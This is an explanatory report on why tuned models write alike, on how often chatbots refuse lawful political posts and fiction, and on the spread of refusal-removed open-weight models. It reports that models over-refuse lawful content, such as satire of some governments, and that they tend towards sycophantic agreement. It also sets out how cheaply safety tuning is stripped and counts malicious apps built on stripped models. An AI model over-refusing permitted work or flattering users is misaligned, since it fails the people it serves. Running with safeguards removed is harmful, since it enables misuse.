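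The favourites also turned up in the base models. When the Llama base model received only the opening of a metaphor about time, it produced comparisons ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the same opening followed the words "Sure! Happy to help", it compared time to a river in 87% of responses. The base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3, prompted the same way, compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of responses. Assistant-like wording in the prompt was enough to make the models write like an assistant, without any tuning.

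This test covered only five metaphors, and Fortier and colleagues tuned only one small model on a tiny set of examples, so the pattern may not hold for whole stories. But Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, report something similar for random choices such as dice rolls. They used 100 different openings for each of 15 tasks. A base model's most likely answers changed a lot with the opening. After instruction tuning, the opening barely mattered, and the model always answered roughly as the base model had after one particular opening. Preference tuning then concentrated the answers further on the same few. They couldn't trace the pattern back to the base model for metaphors or colour names, which have too many possible answers. Peter West is also an author of the metaphor study and the poetry contests, so these results come partly from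 one research group.

Instruction tuning and preference tuning probably both contribute to the narrowing. In West and Potts's hide-and-seek game, the larger model's escape rate fell by about 22 points with instruction tuning and by another 18 with preference tuning. But tuning doesn't always narrow a model's writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers vary more than the answers they are supposed to match, and that further training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

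### How raters' tastes narrow the output

Preference tuning could plausibly make a model favour familiar writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to what they call typicality bias. The people who rate answers tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so when two answers are equally good, they lean towards the more conventional one.

They looked for a preference for typical answers in 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, choosing pairs in which both answers had the same mark for correctness. They measured how typical an answer was by the probability that a base model assigned to it. More typical answers tended to get higher marks for helpfulness, whichever of two base models was used. But helpfulness depends on more than correctness, and a typical answer may also be clearer, so part of this preference could be good judgement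 by the raters.

Their model of a rater's reward for an answer is

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. They estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. Preference tuning looks for the model that earns the most reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability multiplied by *e* to the power (reward/β). The bias term in the reward then turns into the base probability raised to the power α/β. For answers of equal quality, everything else cancels and leaves

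tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bias makes γ greater than one, and a weaker penalty makes it larger. Suppose γ is 3 and a base model picks among three equally good plots for a murder story with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Cubing these gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each cube by that total gives new probabilities of about 78%, 17% and 5%. The chance that two requests produce the same plot rises from 38% to 64%, even though no rater thought the first plot was better.

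This kind of tuning makes the most likely plots even more likely but doesn't change the order of the plots. That fits the river becoming more common and the sandwich never appearing. But raters' bias can't be the whole explanation if Fortier and colleagues are right, because the answers in their study were already alike before any rater had compared them. The simplified formula also applies only when plots are equally good. If raters recognise a strange plot as better, the quality term favours it.

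A power above one has the same mathematical effect as lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely options. Raising the temperature therefore helps, but only somewhat, because it acts on one token at a time and makes mistakes more likely as well as new ideas. In Liu's tests, 38% of questions still had a single group of answers at a temperature of 1.5, down from 62% at 0.3.

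### Asking for five jokes instead of one

Zhang and colleagues suggest a remedy that changes only the request. In their example, a user who asks five times for a joke about coffee gets the same pun about a mugging every time. They suggest asking once for five jokes, with the probability of each. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, so it repeats one particular joke when asked for a single joke but gives a range when asked for a range.

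*Verbalized Sampling* reports the following diversity scores, averaged over several models, on a scale where 100 is the maximum:

| | One answer per request | A list of five | A list of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list accounts for about 60% of the gain for stories and almost 90% for jokes, and adding probabilities accounts for the rest. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human judges rated pairs of jokes 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list, and 3.01 when it added probabilities. For poems the three ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. The researchers estimate that their method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, and larger models benefited more.

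Quality seems to have held up reasonably well, but the judge was another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues found that model judges agree less well with human ratings on answers that people disagree about, and people are likely to disagree often about strange fiction.

However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an outside test, found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original version of Zhang and colleagues' prompt. A small Llama model scored 92.4% and 89.3%. The novelist can probably leave out the probabilities and ask for a long list.

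Both prompts get more variety from an ordinary assistant with its refusals intact, and Zhang and colleagues report no loss of safety from theirs. Tuning therefore left at least part of the variety in the model, and a user could reach it without changing the weights.

### What taking away the refusals changes

None of these studies shows what safety tuning does to a model's writing, because none compared two assistants that differed only in their safety tuning. West and Potts's assistants differ from their base model in all the training that came after text prediction, and safety tuning is only one part of that. So even if aligned models are less original than base models, a model without its safety tuning may not be more original. The two claims are easy to confuse because many people take "aligned" to mean "safe".

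Their measurements suggest that refusals have little to do with the narrowing. Developers don't teach their models to refuse dice rolls or poems about coffee, yet the tuned models were narrower on these requests. The test with "Sure! Happy to help" is even harder to reconcile with the idea that safety tuning causes the narrowing, because the rivers and thieves came to dominate the output of base models, which had no safety tuning.

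Suppose the tuned assistant refuses half of all requests for a violent version of the story, and otherwise picks the three plots 78, 17 and 5 percent of the time. If someone removes the refusals and changes nothing else, the novelist gets twice as many stories, and about four in five still have the same plot. That helps a writer who keeps running into refusals, however common those turn out to be for fiction, but it doesn't make the plots more varied.

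A careless tester could easily mistake a drop in refusals for more varied writing. Refusals tend to sound alike, so a set of answers that is half refusals will get a low diversity score, and the score will rise when stories replace the refusals. A fair test would have to use requests that the original model already answered.

In practice, removing refusals changes other things too, which might conceivably include the variety of a model's writing. The closest thing to a direct test is a finance study. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open-weight models with refusal-removed versions by a single maker. "Abliteration" is a nickname for one way of removing refusals. Each of the four models predicted whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, making every prediction five times. The original models never refused the task, so any difference had to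 be a side effect.

The altered models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in one pair and 7.4 in the other. When they had to criticise their own decisions, they wrote slightly more and used fewer words of doubt. But their predictions were no more varied. In all four models, the answer changed between repeats in only 5% to 9% of cases. The only sign of widening was in the time span the models chose for their predictions. In one pair, the original picked a single week about 95% of the time and the altered version about 55%, while both models in the other pair almost always picked a week.

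This draft by one independent researcher can't settle anything about fiction, partly because a choice between up and down leaves very little room for originality. It does suggest that removing refusals may change the tone of a model's prose. Giving a murderer fewer doubts could improve a monologue, but if all twenty monologues change in the same way, they are no more varied than before.

One altered model in Fafuła's tests came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to throw out the results and run that part again. An earlier pilot had produced much less stable answers, largely because it used a more complicated prompt and compressed copies of the models. People who try a refusal-removed model at home and find it wilder than the original may sometimes be seeing faults like these.

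We found no sound comparison of refusal-removed models with their originals on creative writing, though one may exist. It wouldn't be difficult for researchers to give both versions the same harmless story prompts at the same settings, group the answers by meaning, and have readers who don't know which model wrote which story rate them for novelty and quality. Without such a comparison, the claim that removing refusals makes a model more creative rests on users' impressions.

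Comparisons between commercial models don't support the idea that removing refusals widens a model's writing either. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, measured how much each model's answers to the same prompt differed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the widest range, while xAI's Grok 3 Beta and two Llama models tended to repeat themselves. If refusing less led to more variety, Grok might have been expected to beat Claude, since later Grok models refuse fairly little and later Claude models refuse many biology requests. This is only a hint, because the refusal evidence comes from later versions than the ones tested and the companies differ in many other ways.

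An assistant trained without refusals from the start has the same problem as one that lost them later, because it has also had instruction tuning. Fortier and colleagues saw favourites emerge after about a thousand examples, and Hermes 4 was trained on about 5 million. Of the four kinds of unconstrained model, only the base model has not had this tuning. West and Potts make the best case for its originality, but they don't want large, untested base models in general circulation. A novelist who uses one anyway has reason to choose the prompt carefully. In Fortier and colleagues' tests, well-known metaphors in the prompt made the output more conventional, and unusual ones made it moderately less so.

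## Refused fiction and unpopular opinions

The more often ordinary assistants refuse lawful fiction and argument, the more a writer gains from a model without refusals. Researchers have measured these refusals fairly well for political opinions but much less well for fiction.

### What counts as over-refusal

A refusal is an over-refusal only if the request was both lawful and harmless. A lawyer can usually tell whether a request was lawful, but harmlessness is harder to settle because people disagree about which words do harm. In *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an essay for the American free-speech group FIRE, Mchangama reports a survey of 33 countries. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might, for instance, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Most democracies protect that kind of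 speech. Some of the refusals that Mchangama counts as failures may therefore be what much of the public wants from a chatbot.

In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) give a reason to override public opinion on what chatbots should refuse: a chatbot's answer generally reaches only the person who asked for it, whereas a social media post also reaches people who didn't. They would therefore apply most limits on hateful speech at the point of publication. This works well for a novelist whose draft nobody else will see for a year, but less well when someone wants a thousand posts by this evening, because publishing them takes almost no further effort and a moderator has to catch each one.

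Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In the 2024 test, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama asked the chatbot Pi for the arguments of people who think transgender women shouldn't compete in women's tournaments. Pi spent 55 words on those arguments and 92 on rebutting them. They counted this as an acceptable answer, though a user who wanted to hear the case made properly might not. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the study behind the figures that Suzor reported, used a stricter rule and counted a satirical limerick with nothing critical in it as a refusal. These differences make percentages from different tests hard to compare.

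### What people want from a contrarian model

People who ask for a contrarian model may want it to argue an unpopular view on request. They may want it to bring up unpopular views unasked, so that its answer to a question about nuclear power includes the minority position as well as the usual one. Or they may want it to disagree with them, and to keep disagreeing when they push back.

Removing refusals directly helps only when a user asks the model to argue for an unpopular opinion. Leaving the minority position out of an answer about nuclear power is not a refusal. The omission reflects what the model learned to produce as a good answer, so it will remain after the refusals are removed.

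Removing refusals may even make a model worse for someone who wants disagreement. Language models already tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, a fault researchers call sycophancy, and the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew was an extreme case. Refusing is at least one way for a model to go against its user, and removing it would not in itself make the model more likely to tell users that their theory is wrong. Fafuła's altered models used fewer words of doubt than the originals, which is a small hint that disagreement may become less likely. This is partly a guess, because a model could comply with every request and still begin each answer by telling the user they're mistaken.

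### Lawful but controversial posts

The best-known measurements of refused opinions come from The Future of Free Speech, which gave each chatbot 28 prompts in a 2024 test. Ten asked for the arguments behind a controversial claim, and 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one side of a dispute. (Mchangama gave the total as 268 prompts in his FIRE essay and in Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here’s why that matters*, but the published results cover five chatbots, which makes only 140.) On average, the chatbots supplied the arguments 94% of the time and the posts 39% of the time. Anthropic's Claude wrote none of the posts.

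The refusals were lopsided. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post defending transgender women's participation in women's tournaments, and none wrote one opposing it. Yet in a Gallup poll from the year before, 69% of Americans had said that transgender athletes should compete only on teams that match their birth gender. None of the chatbots would argue for banning abortion, a minority view in America, and four argued against a ban. Claude refused both sides on every issue.

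OpenAI's published rules don't seem to have required these refusals. The company's tool for checking text against its usage policies flagged one of the 28 prompts, while ChatGPT refused eight.

When the team repeated the exercise a year later, the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic refused 26% of prompts, down from 49% (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025). Mchangama says refusals fell from over 40% to about 25%, which understates the improvement because the earlier figure seems to include chatbots from two companies that weren't retested and that refused less on average.

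Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger version in August and September 2025, with 64 prompts for each of eight models. The topics included reparations for slavery, Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election, and whether Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. The table gives the share of prompts that each model accepted.

| Model | Arguments (24 prompts) | Facebook posts (40 prompts) | All 64 | Same company in the 2024 test |
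|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
| Meta Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% | |

The prompts had changed since 2024, which may explain some of the improvement but is unlikely to explain all of Google's rise from 46% to 91%. The American and French models never refused a request for arguments, only requests for posts, which a user can publish as they stand.

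Llama 4's result is the most relevant to the dispute over local models. It's an open-weight model, and it refused only three of the 64 prompts with its safety tuning in place. Somebody who wants a downloadable model that will argue about reparations or Le Pen doesn't need one with that tuning removed. Meta also reports that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4.

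These are still small tests. The researchers chose the topics, wrote only in English, and sent each prompt to each model once. They also accepted answers that came with counterarguments. The Future of Free Speech reports that outright refusals have become rare, but finds modest evidence of "soft moderation", where a model argues against what the user asked for. Some of the apparent loosening could be models arguing back instead of refusing. That may be better for a curious reader, but it's annoying for someone who needs a one-sided speech for a debating club.

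It's harder to say how much further companies loosened their models in 2026. The Oversight Board tested ten commercial models that March, most of them 2025 versions. The models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about governments that tolerate criticism. That rate looks broadly similar to the 2025 results, although the prompts were different.

### Dark scenes and company rules

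There is much less evidence about fiction. None of these tests asked for a scene from a novel. The closest they came was the Oversight Board's limericks, which the Board's headline figure combines with protest flyers, and a rude limerick about a president is very different from a torture scene. The complaint that assistants won't write dark fiction may well be justified, but these tests neither support nor refute it.

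The companies' written rules give some idea of the limits a novelist might face. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that Google was the only one of the eight to mention art in connection with its rules on hateful content. Google says it may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", which the researchers considered too vague to count. DeepSeek prohibited anything "offensive" or "vulgar", which would rule out many published books. xAI had no hate-speech policy and warned users in its terms to expect coarse language, sexual situations and violence if they asked for them. Rules like these don't show how often a model refuses, since the models of most companies with vague rules answered most of the political prompts.

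An assistant can also spoil a scene without refusing to write it. It might make the murderer secretly remorseful, or cut away before the murder. A tester who counted only refusals would miss this. A novelist might also overlook it when downloading a model modified to stop refusing, which may still soften scenes as the original did.

### Governments that models won't mock

The Oversight Board's study provides a better reason to alter models than any measurement so far about fiction. The Board compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It picked four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and sent every request five times. Models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the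 restrictive group and 14% of those about the permissive group. Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand or Xi Jinping, according to the Associated Press story on PBS News, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

The Board had turned off the hosting companies' extra filters and instructed every model to follow the user's request exactly. The refusals therefore probably came from the models' weights. Three of the ten models, two from DeepSeek and one from Meta, are open-weight, so people who download them get the same tendency to refuse.

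Some of this caution may be reasonable, since a protest flyer can get somebody arrested in Bangkok. But the Board sent its requests from Australia, where a limerick seems unlikely to endanger anyone. Gemini 3 Pro explained one refusal by citing Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarchy. Other explanations cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, although the same model had just criticised Trump or King Charles by name. The Board could not find such a policy, and it warns that a model's account of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

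It doesn't identify the cause. Developers may have added restrictions deliberately, or the models may have picked them up from their training data. Ten places is also a small sample, and the two groups differ in other ways. English-language text presumably contains far more jokes about American presidents than about Cambodian prime ministers, which gives models more examples to learn from.

The evidence is clearer for Chinese models. In the 2025 test, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the only models that refused to list arguments, and every refusal concerned a topic sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs, or Taiwan. Mchangama explains in a FIRE essay that Chinese developers have to uphold "core socialist values" even in models they release in the West. Chinese companies also make the best downloadable models, so a user who wants the most capable local model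 may have to accept the most political refusals. Wanting to remove these refusals is a good reason to alter a model, and it is unrelated to wanting instructions for making bombs.

However, a model that stops refusing questions about Tiananmen may just give the official answer. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* study that found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and can influence models' answers about China. The American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and removing refusals would not correct that slant.

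Fixing a slanted answer requires teaching the model a better one. In 2025, the American company Perplexity tried this with R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it trained further to answer questions Chinese censors restrict. Such retraining can focus on a few political topics without changing refusals about weapons. But someone still has to choose the correct answers, which is easy when the question is whether soldiers killed protesters in 1989 and much harder when it is whether Taiwan is a country. Perplexity named the model after the year of American independence, which suggests that the company had values of its own.

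### Taking sides without refusing

Several research teams have given language models political quizzes, and most found that the models lean somewhat left of the American centre. One of these researchers, David Rozado, found that base models were relatively unbiased and tuned models leaned left, which fits the suspicion that companies add the slant during tuning. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. The legal scholar Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise that companies do this speculative and thinks the Oversight Board found a more real problem.

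The quizzes are weak evidence because, as Paul Röttger and colleagues showed, a model's answers can change when a question is trivially reworded or when the model can reply freely instead of choosing from a list. Even if tuning did push the models left, removing the refusals wouldn't obviously push them back.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, avoided some of these problems. They took 107 American controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, from gun control to whether golf is a sport, and had a language model reword the questions neutrally. They asked five models all 107 questions, and asked another four models the ten on which those five disagreed most. Each model had to choose a side, first with no arguments to read, then with arguments for one side only, then with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and finally with equal numbers for each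 side. They used six wordings of every question and repeated each 15 times.

When given no arguments to read, the models gave the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue. All of them always agreed that AI is good for society. Apart from Claude Opus 4, they refused to answer an average of 0.2% of the time. So a model can answer practically everything and still take the same side nearly every time. The side it takes may depend on the model. Seven models overwhelmingly favoured scrapping the American penny, while the smallest Llama favoured keeping it in every trial, and neither answer is more "uncensored" than the other.

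A fixed answer isn't necessarily biased, because some of these questions may have a right answer. The test also forced a choice that a good assistant might decline to make. Claude Opus 4 often refused, including 83.3% of the time on gun control. Its refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones, so they did little to keep the model from taking political positions.

The Oversight Board saw a similar pattern in its opinion questions. Models refused to give an opinion at about the same rate for restrictive and permissive governments. When they did answer, they were more likely to support the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones, often because of the danger to the protester. Removing all the refusals from these models would presumably just produce more of those opinions.

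Triedman and Shmatikov mainly studied how easily arguments change a model's position, which they call open-mindedness. Claude 3.5 Haiku was split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It always supported removal after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. The largest Llama condemned the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health-insurance law, in 100% of trials after reading only criticisms. Adding one argument in the law's favour cut that to 6.7%.

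They combine such shifts into a score for each issue:

score = (100/9) × the sum of (weight × change in the share of answers)

The sum includes only the sets of arguments that flip the model's usual answer. Balanced sets have a weight of 3, three-to-one sets 2, and one-sided sets 1. For example, if a model supports a position 67% of the time, but 14% of the time after a three-to-one set against it, the change of 0.53 is multiplied by 2 to give 1.06, which adds about 12 points to the score. On the ten most disputed issues, Grok 3 had the highest average at 10.58 and Grok 3 mini the lowest at 5.67.

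The scores look very low for models that can change sides after one paragraph, mostly because of the formula. A model that drops from 100% support to 55% scores zero because it hasn't changed sides, and arguments for the side it already favours can't raise the score either. Giving the most weight to balanced sets is also debatable, since a model that changes sides after reading an equal number of arguments for each may never have had much of a view.

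Triedman and Shmatikov describe the score as a measure of how easily somebody could manipulate the model's opinions, for instance by planting articles that it will find when it searches the web. They don't claim that a high score is good. A user who wants a sparring partner also has reason to be wary of a high score, because a good opponent yields only to strong arguments, and this test doesn't distinguish strong arguments from poor ones.

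### A bigot, a dead theory and a false alarm

Suppose a novelist wants a chapter narrated by a segregationist landlord in 1960s Alabama who is charming, funny and never sorry. The request is lawful and the harm is slight, because readers know that a narrator isn't the author, so refusing it would be over-refusal. The 2025 results are mildly encouraging, because American models readily set out opinions that belonged to other people, as a narrator's do. A model seems more likely to disappoint the novelist by giving the landlord doubts early on than by refusing, and an altered model might do the same. Refusing would prevent very little harm even if someone could post the monologue as their own opinion, because people who want racist posts can already find plenty.

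A history student might want the best case for the steady-state theory, which held that the universe had no beginning. Most astronomers gave it up after the discovery of the cosmic microwave background in 1965. No company has much reason to refuse this request, but the model may not know enough to argue the case well. A good answer would explain that early estimates made the Big Bang universe younger than the Earth, a problem the steady-state theory avoided. An answer like Pi's, with more rebuttal than argument, would be useless. An answer from a model too eager to please might be worse, if it made up evidence. If the student then asks whether the theory is true, the model should say it isn't, even if the student has come to favor it.

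A false medical claim written to persuade is the hardest of these cases. Suppose a man asks for a Facebook post to convince parents that the measles vaccine causes autism. The post would be lawful in many countries. The human rights treaty that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues use as their standard doesn't let a government ban a statement merely because it's false, though it allows restrictions that are necessary to protect public health. But the post can still be harmful, since parents who believe it may leave a child unvaccinated. Refusing to write it is therefore not over-refusal, and a free-speech test shouldn't count it as such.

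A badly worded rule can still prohibit legitimate work. Anthropic's policy prohibited "false or misleading information related to medical, health or science issues". Read literally, this covers a quack's sales pitch in a novel and a sample leaflet that a nursing teacher gives students to critique. A sensible assistant could write the novelist's pitch for an invented remedy and give the teacher the leaflet with each false claim marked and corrected, while still turning down the post.

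Someone who wants a post against a real vaccine can claim to be a novelist, and the model can't check. But if the model writes a quack's pitch for an invented remedy, that person gets very little to use against the vaccine, while an actual novelist gets most of what the scene needs.

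## How common refusal-removed models have become

Anyone can now remove the safety tuning from downloaded weights cheaply and without expert skill, and more than a thousand accounts have published models modified this way. Writers who are tired of refusals can use these models instead of waiting for a company to relax its rules.

The most detailed count so far is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. Its researchers searched Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, for 55 telltale terms and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages of files that usually hold one model each. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected 30% as false positives.

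That left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were originals, which the publisher had altered, and 8,164 were compressed copies of altered models. The rest were blends of several models or datasets for making more altered models. Compression stores each weight less precisely, which makes the file small enough for an ordinary computer but usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

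Production of refusal-removed models sped up sharply in November 2025, after a new tool automated the work. People published about 89 original models a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of accounts making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, though most accounts made only one.

10a Labs credits the tool with the increase. It accounted for none of the originals in October and more than half of them in November, but its share in early 2026 was still only 54%. At 338 originals a month, about 155 showed no sign of having come from the tool, well above the old monthly total of 89. Either people were also making more altered models in other ways, or some of the tool's output went unrecognised. Unrecognised output is quite possible, since 21% of all the originals showed no sign of how they had been altered.

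About 41% of the entries are small models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, which suits a laptop or a home graphics card. Models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new entries in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed near half since then. 10a Labs attributes this to the general popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the rise is not necessarily evidence that people want to remove Chinese political refusals.

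### Counts from 3,500 to 29,000

Other published figures vary by a factor of about eight. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports an earlier search of Hugging Face. NPR, in the story carried by WXXI News, gave the number of models listed under the nickname of one removal method. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times article in The Irish Times, quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann on the output of his tool. The largest figure comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, and appears in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

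| Source | What the figure covers | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories found by keyword, copies included | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Originals only | March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Originals, copies, blends and datasets | March 2026 | 12,360 |
| WXXI News | Models listed under one method's nickname | 2026 | over 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | Models made with one tool, according to its developer | 2026 | over 3,500 |
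| CBS News | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards | Autumn 2026 | over 29,000 |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether copies are counted. NPR's figure of 6,000 presumably includes them, because it exceeds the number of originals that 10a Labs found across all methods. The census percentages imply roughly 800 originals from Weidmann's tool by early March. His own figure of 3,500 is higher, but it is from a later date and may include copies too. He is also not a neutral source on his tool's popularity.

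Sokhansanj's search terms, which included "roleplay", "unsafe" and "jailbreak", also affect the count. Someone may have built a role-play model for interactive fiction without changing its refusals, and a researcher may have made an "unsafe" model to use in tests. One of the ten most prolific accounts on his list has a name that suggests it belongs to alignment researchers.

Tech Against Terrorism counted repositories by what they advertise, so its total of 29,000 probably includes some false positives. If 30% are false, the same share that GPT-5 rejected in the census, about 20,000 remain. That is close to what you would expect from the census, since people were adding around 1,000 repositories a month in early 2026. This rough calculation suggests that the number kept growing at about the same pace over the summer.

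None of these figures says how many people use the models. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, with no data for about a tenth of the repositories. That sounds enormous, but one small, ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million on its own. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so somebody who starts a fresh rented computer every morning may add one each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads. (The abstract attributes this share to the top 5% of accounts, which appears to be a slip.)

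One well-known person could also reach more new users than hundreds of obscure repositories. Tom's Hardware reported that the YouTuber PewDiePie recently presented a refusal-removed assistant for home computers, built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. He says he set a limit at harming oneself or others, so even a model labeled refusal-removed may keep some restrictions.

### What people build with them

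10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an altered model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, so the ambiguous group may include harmless ones.

The malicious category is broad. It includes applications designed for hacking, fraud or malware, but also those designed for "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which might include an erotic story generator. 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators. Even if all 266 were malicious, and each application had only one category, at least 145 of the 411 would be something else. Some of the cybersecurity tools may also belong to professionals hired to find weak points in their clients' systems by attacking them.

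A language model classified the applications in a single pass, and nobody compared its answers with human judgments or measured its error rate. Checking would help correct mislabelled applications, but it wouldn't show what users intend. A programmer can give a menacing name to a program that can do little harm, and a fraudster can do plenty of damage with a plain chatbot from the ambiguous group. Criminals also have good reason not to publish their code on GitHub, so the share of users who mean harm could be higher or lower than 25%.

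10a Labs argues that even in the ambiguous applications, leaving out the safeguards was a deliberate design choice. But about 30% of the applications use Hartford's Dolphin models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the models' default place in a popular download registry, where a developer can add one with very little effort. Some developers may therefore have picked the model that was easiest to install, without deliberately choosing to leave out safeguards.

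Developers were creating about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the new tool multiplied the supply of altered models, and coincided with improvements in the registry. This timing also suggests that making altered models convenient may matter more than making more of them.

Few of the applications that 10a Labs found are for fiction. It counted 76 for sexual role-play and 16 for sexual storytelling, which together make up less than 6% of the total and have very few followers. Novelists may still use altered models, since general-purpose chatbots make up 37% of the applications and a novelist needs nothing more specialised. But the claim that creative writing drives the demand would need other evidence.

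### Why deleting an original changes little

When a maker deletes an altered model, copies stay online in other people's accounts, in formats for different software, and on more than one registry. No single company controls them all, and anyone who has downloaded the model still has it on their own disk.

There are about 2.4 compressed copies for each original on average, but they are spread unevenly. Other people have made roughly 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, or more than nine each. Without that maker, the average drops to just under two. Some originals presumably have no copies, so deleting one of those may remove it from public view.

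The people who remove refusals from models are mostly not the ones who copy them. Only 24% of the makers also redistribute models, and three accounts produced 52% of all the compressed copies. The largest account takes public requests and fills them using partly automated software. Losing one of these three accounts would therefore affect far more models than losing a typical maker.

After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest copier disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had published. 10a Labs says that the models persist as copies elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many survived. It infers this from how widely people copy these models. The inference is sensible, but a researcher could test it directly by checking which of a few hundred deleted models are still available a month later.

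The compressed copies may also matter less than 10a Labs suggests. Sokhansanj found that versions with little or no compression were the most downloaded, even though more than half of the repositories used a format designed for home hardware. 10a Labs treats compression as the step that makes a model usable, which is probably right for people with ordinary computers.

Even if every altered copy were deleted, people could make new ones from the original model, which would still be available. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Tech Against Terrorism found that altered versions of popular models usually appear in less than three days. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* calls the release of open-weight models potentially irreversible because people can probably remove the guardrails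 from all of them.

### Paying for a model that doesn't refuse

Some people would rather pay for access to a model than set one up at home. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic and several it advertises as uncensored. According to 10a Labs, the company commissioned Hartford to make one of the uncensored models from a Mistral model, and it reportedly refuses 2.2% of the time. Volunteers then published 73 copies of it, which people who had never been Venice.ai customers got for free.

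Venice charges 20 cents per million tokens of input for its basic uncensored model and 50 cents for its role-play model. A million tokens is several novels' worth of text, so the price won't deter many writers. Privacy concerns might deter some, because the models don't run on their own computers.

A newer company, Abliteration.ai, has existed since 2025 and caters to security testers. Around the start of September 2026, it began offering an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Abliteration.ai advertises AI that "doesn't say no", but a spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers can also add their own limits, much as Hartford proposed.

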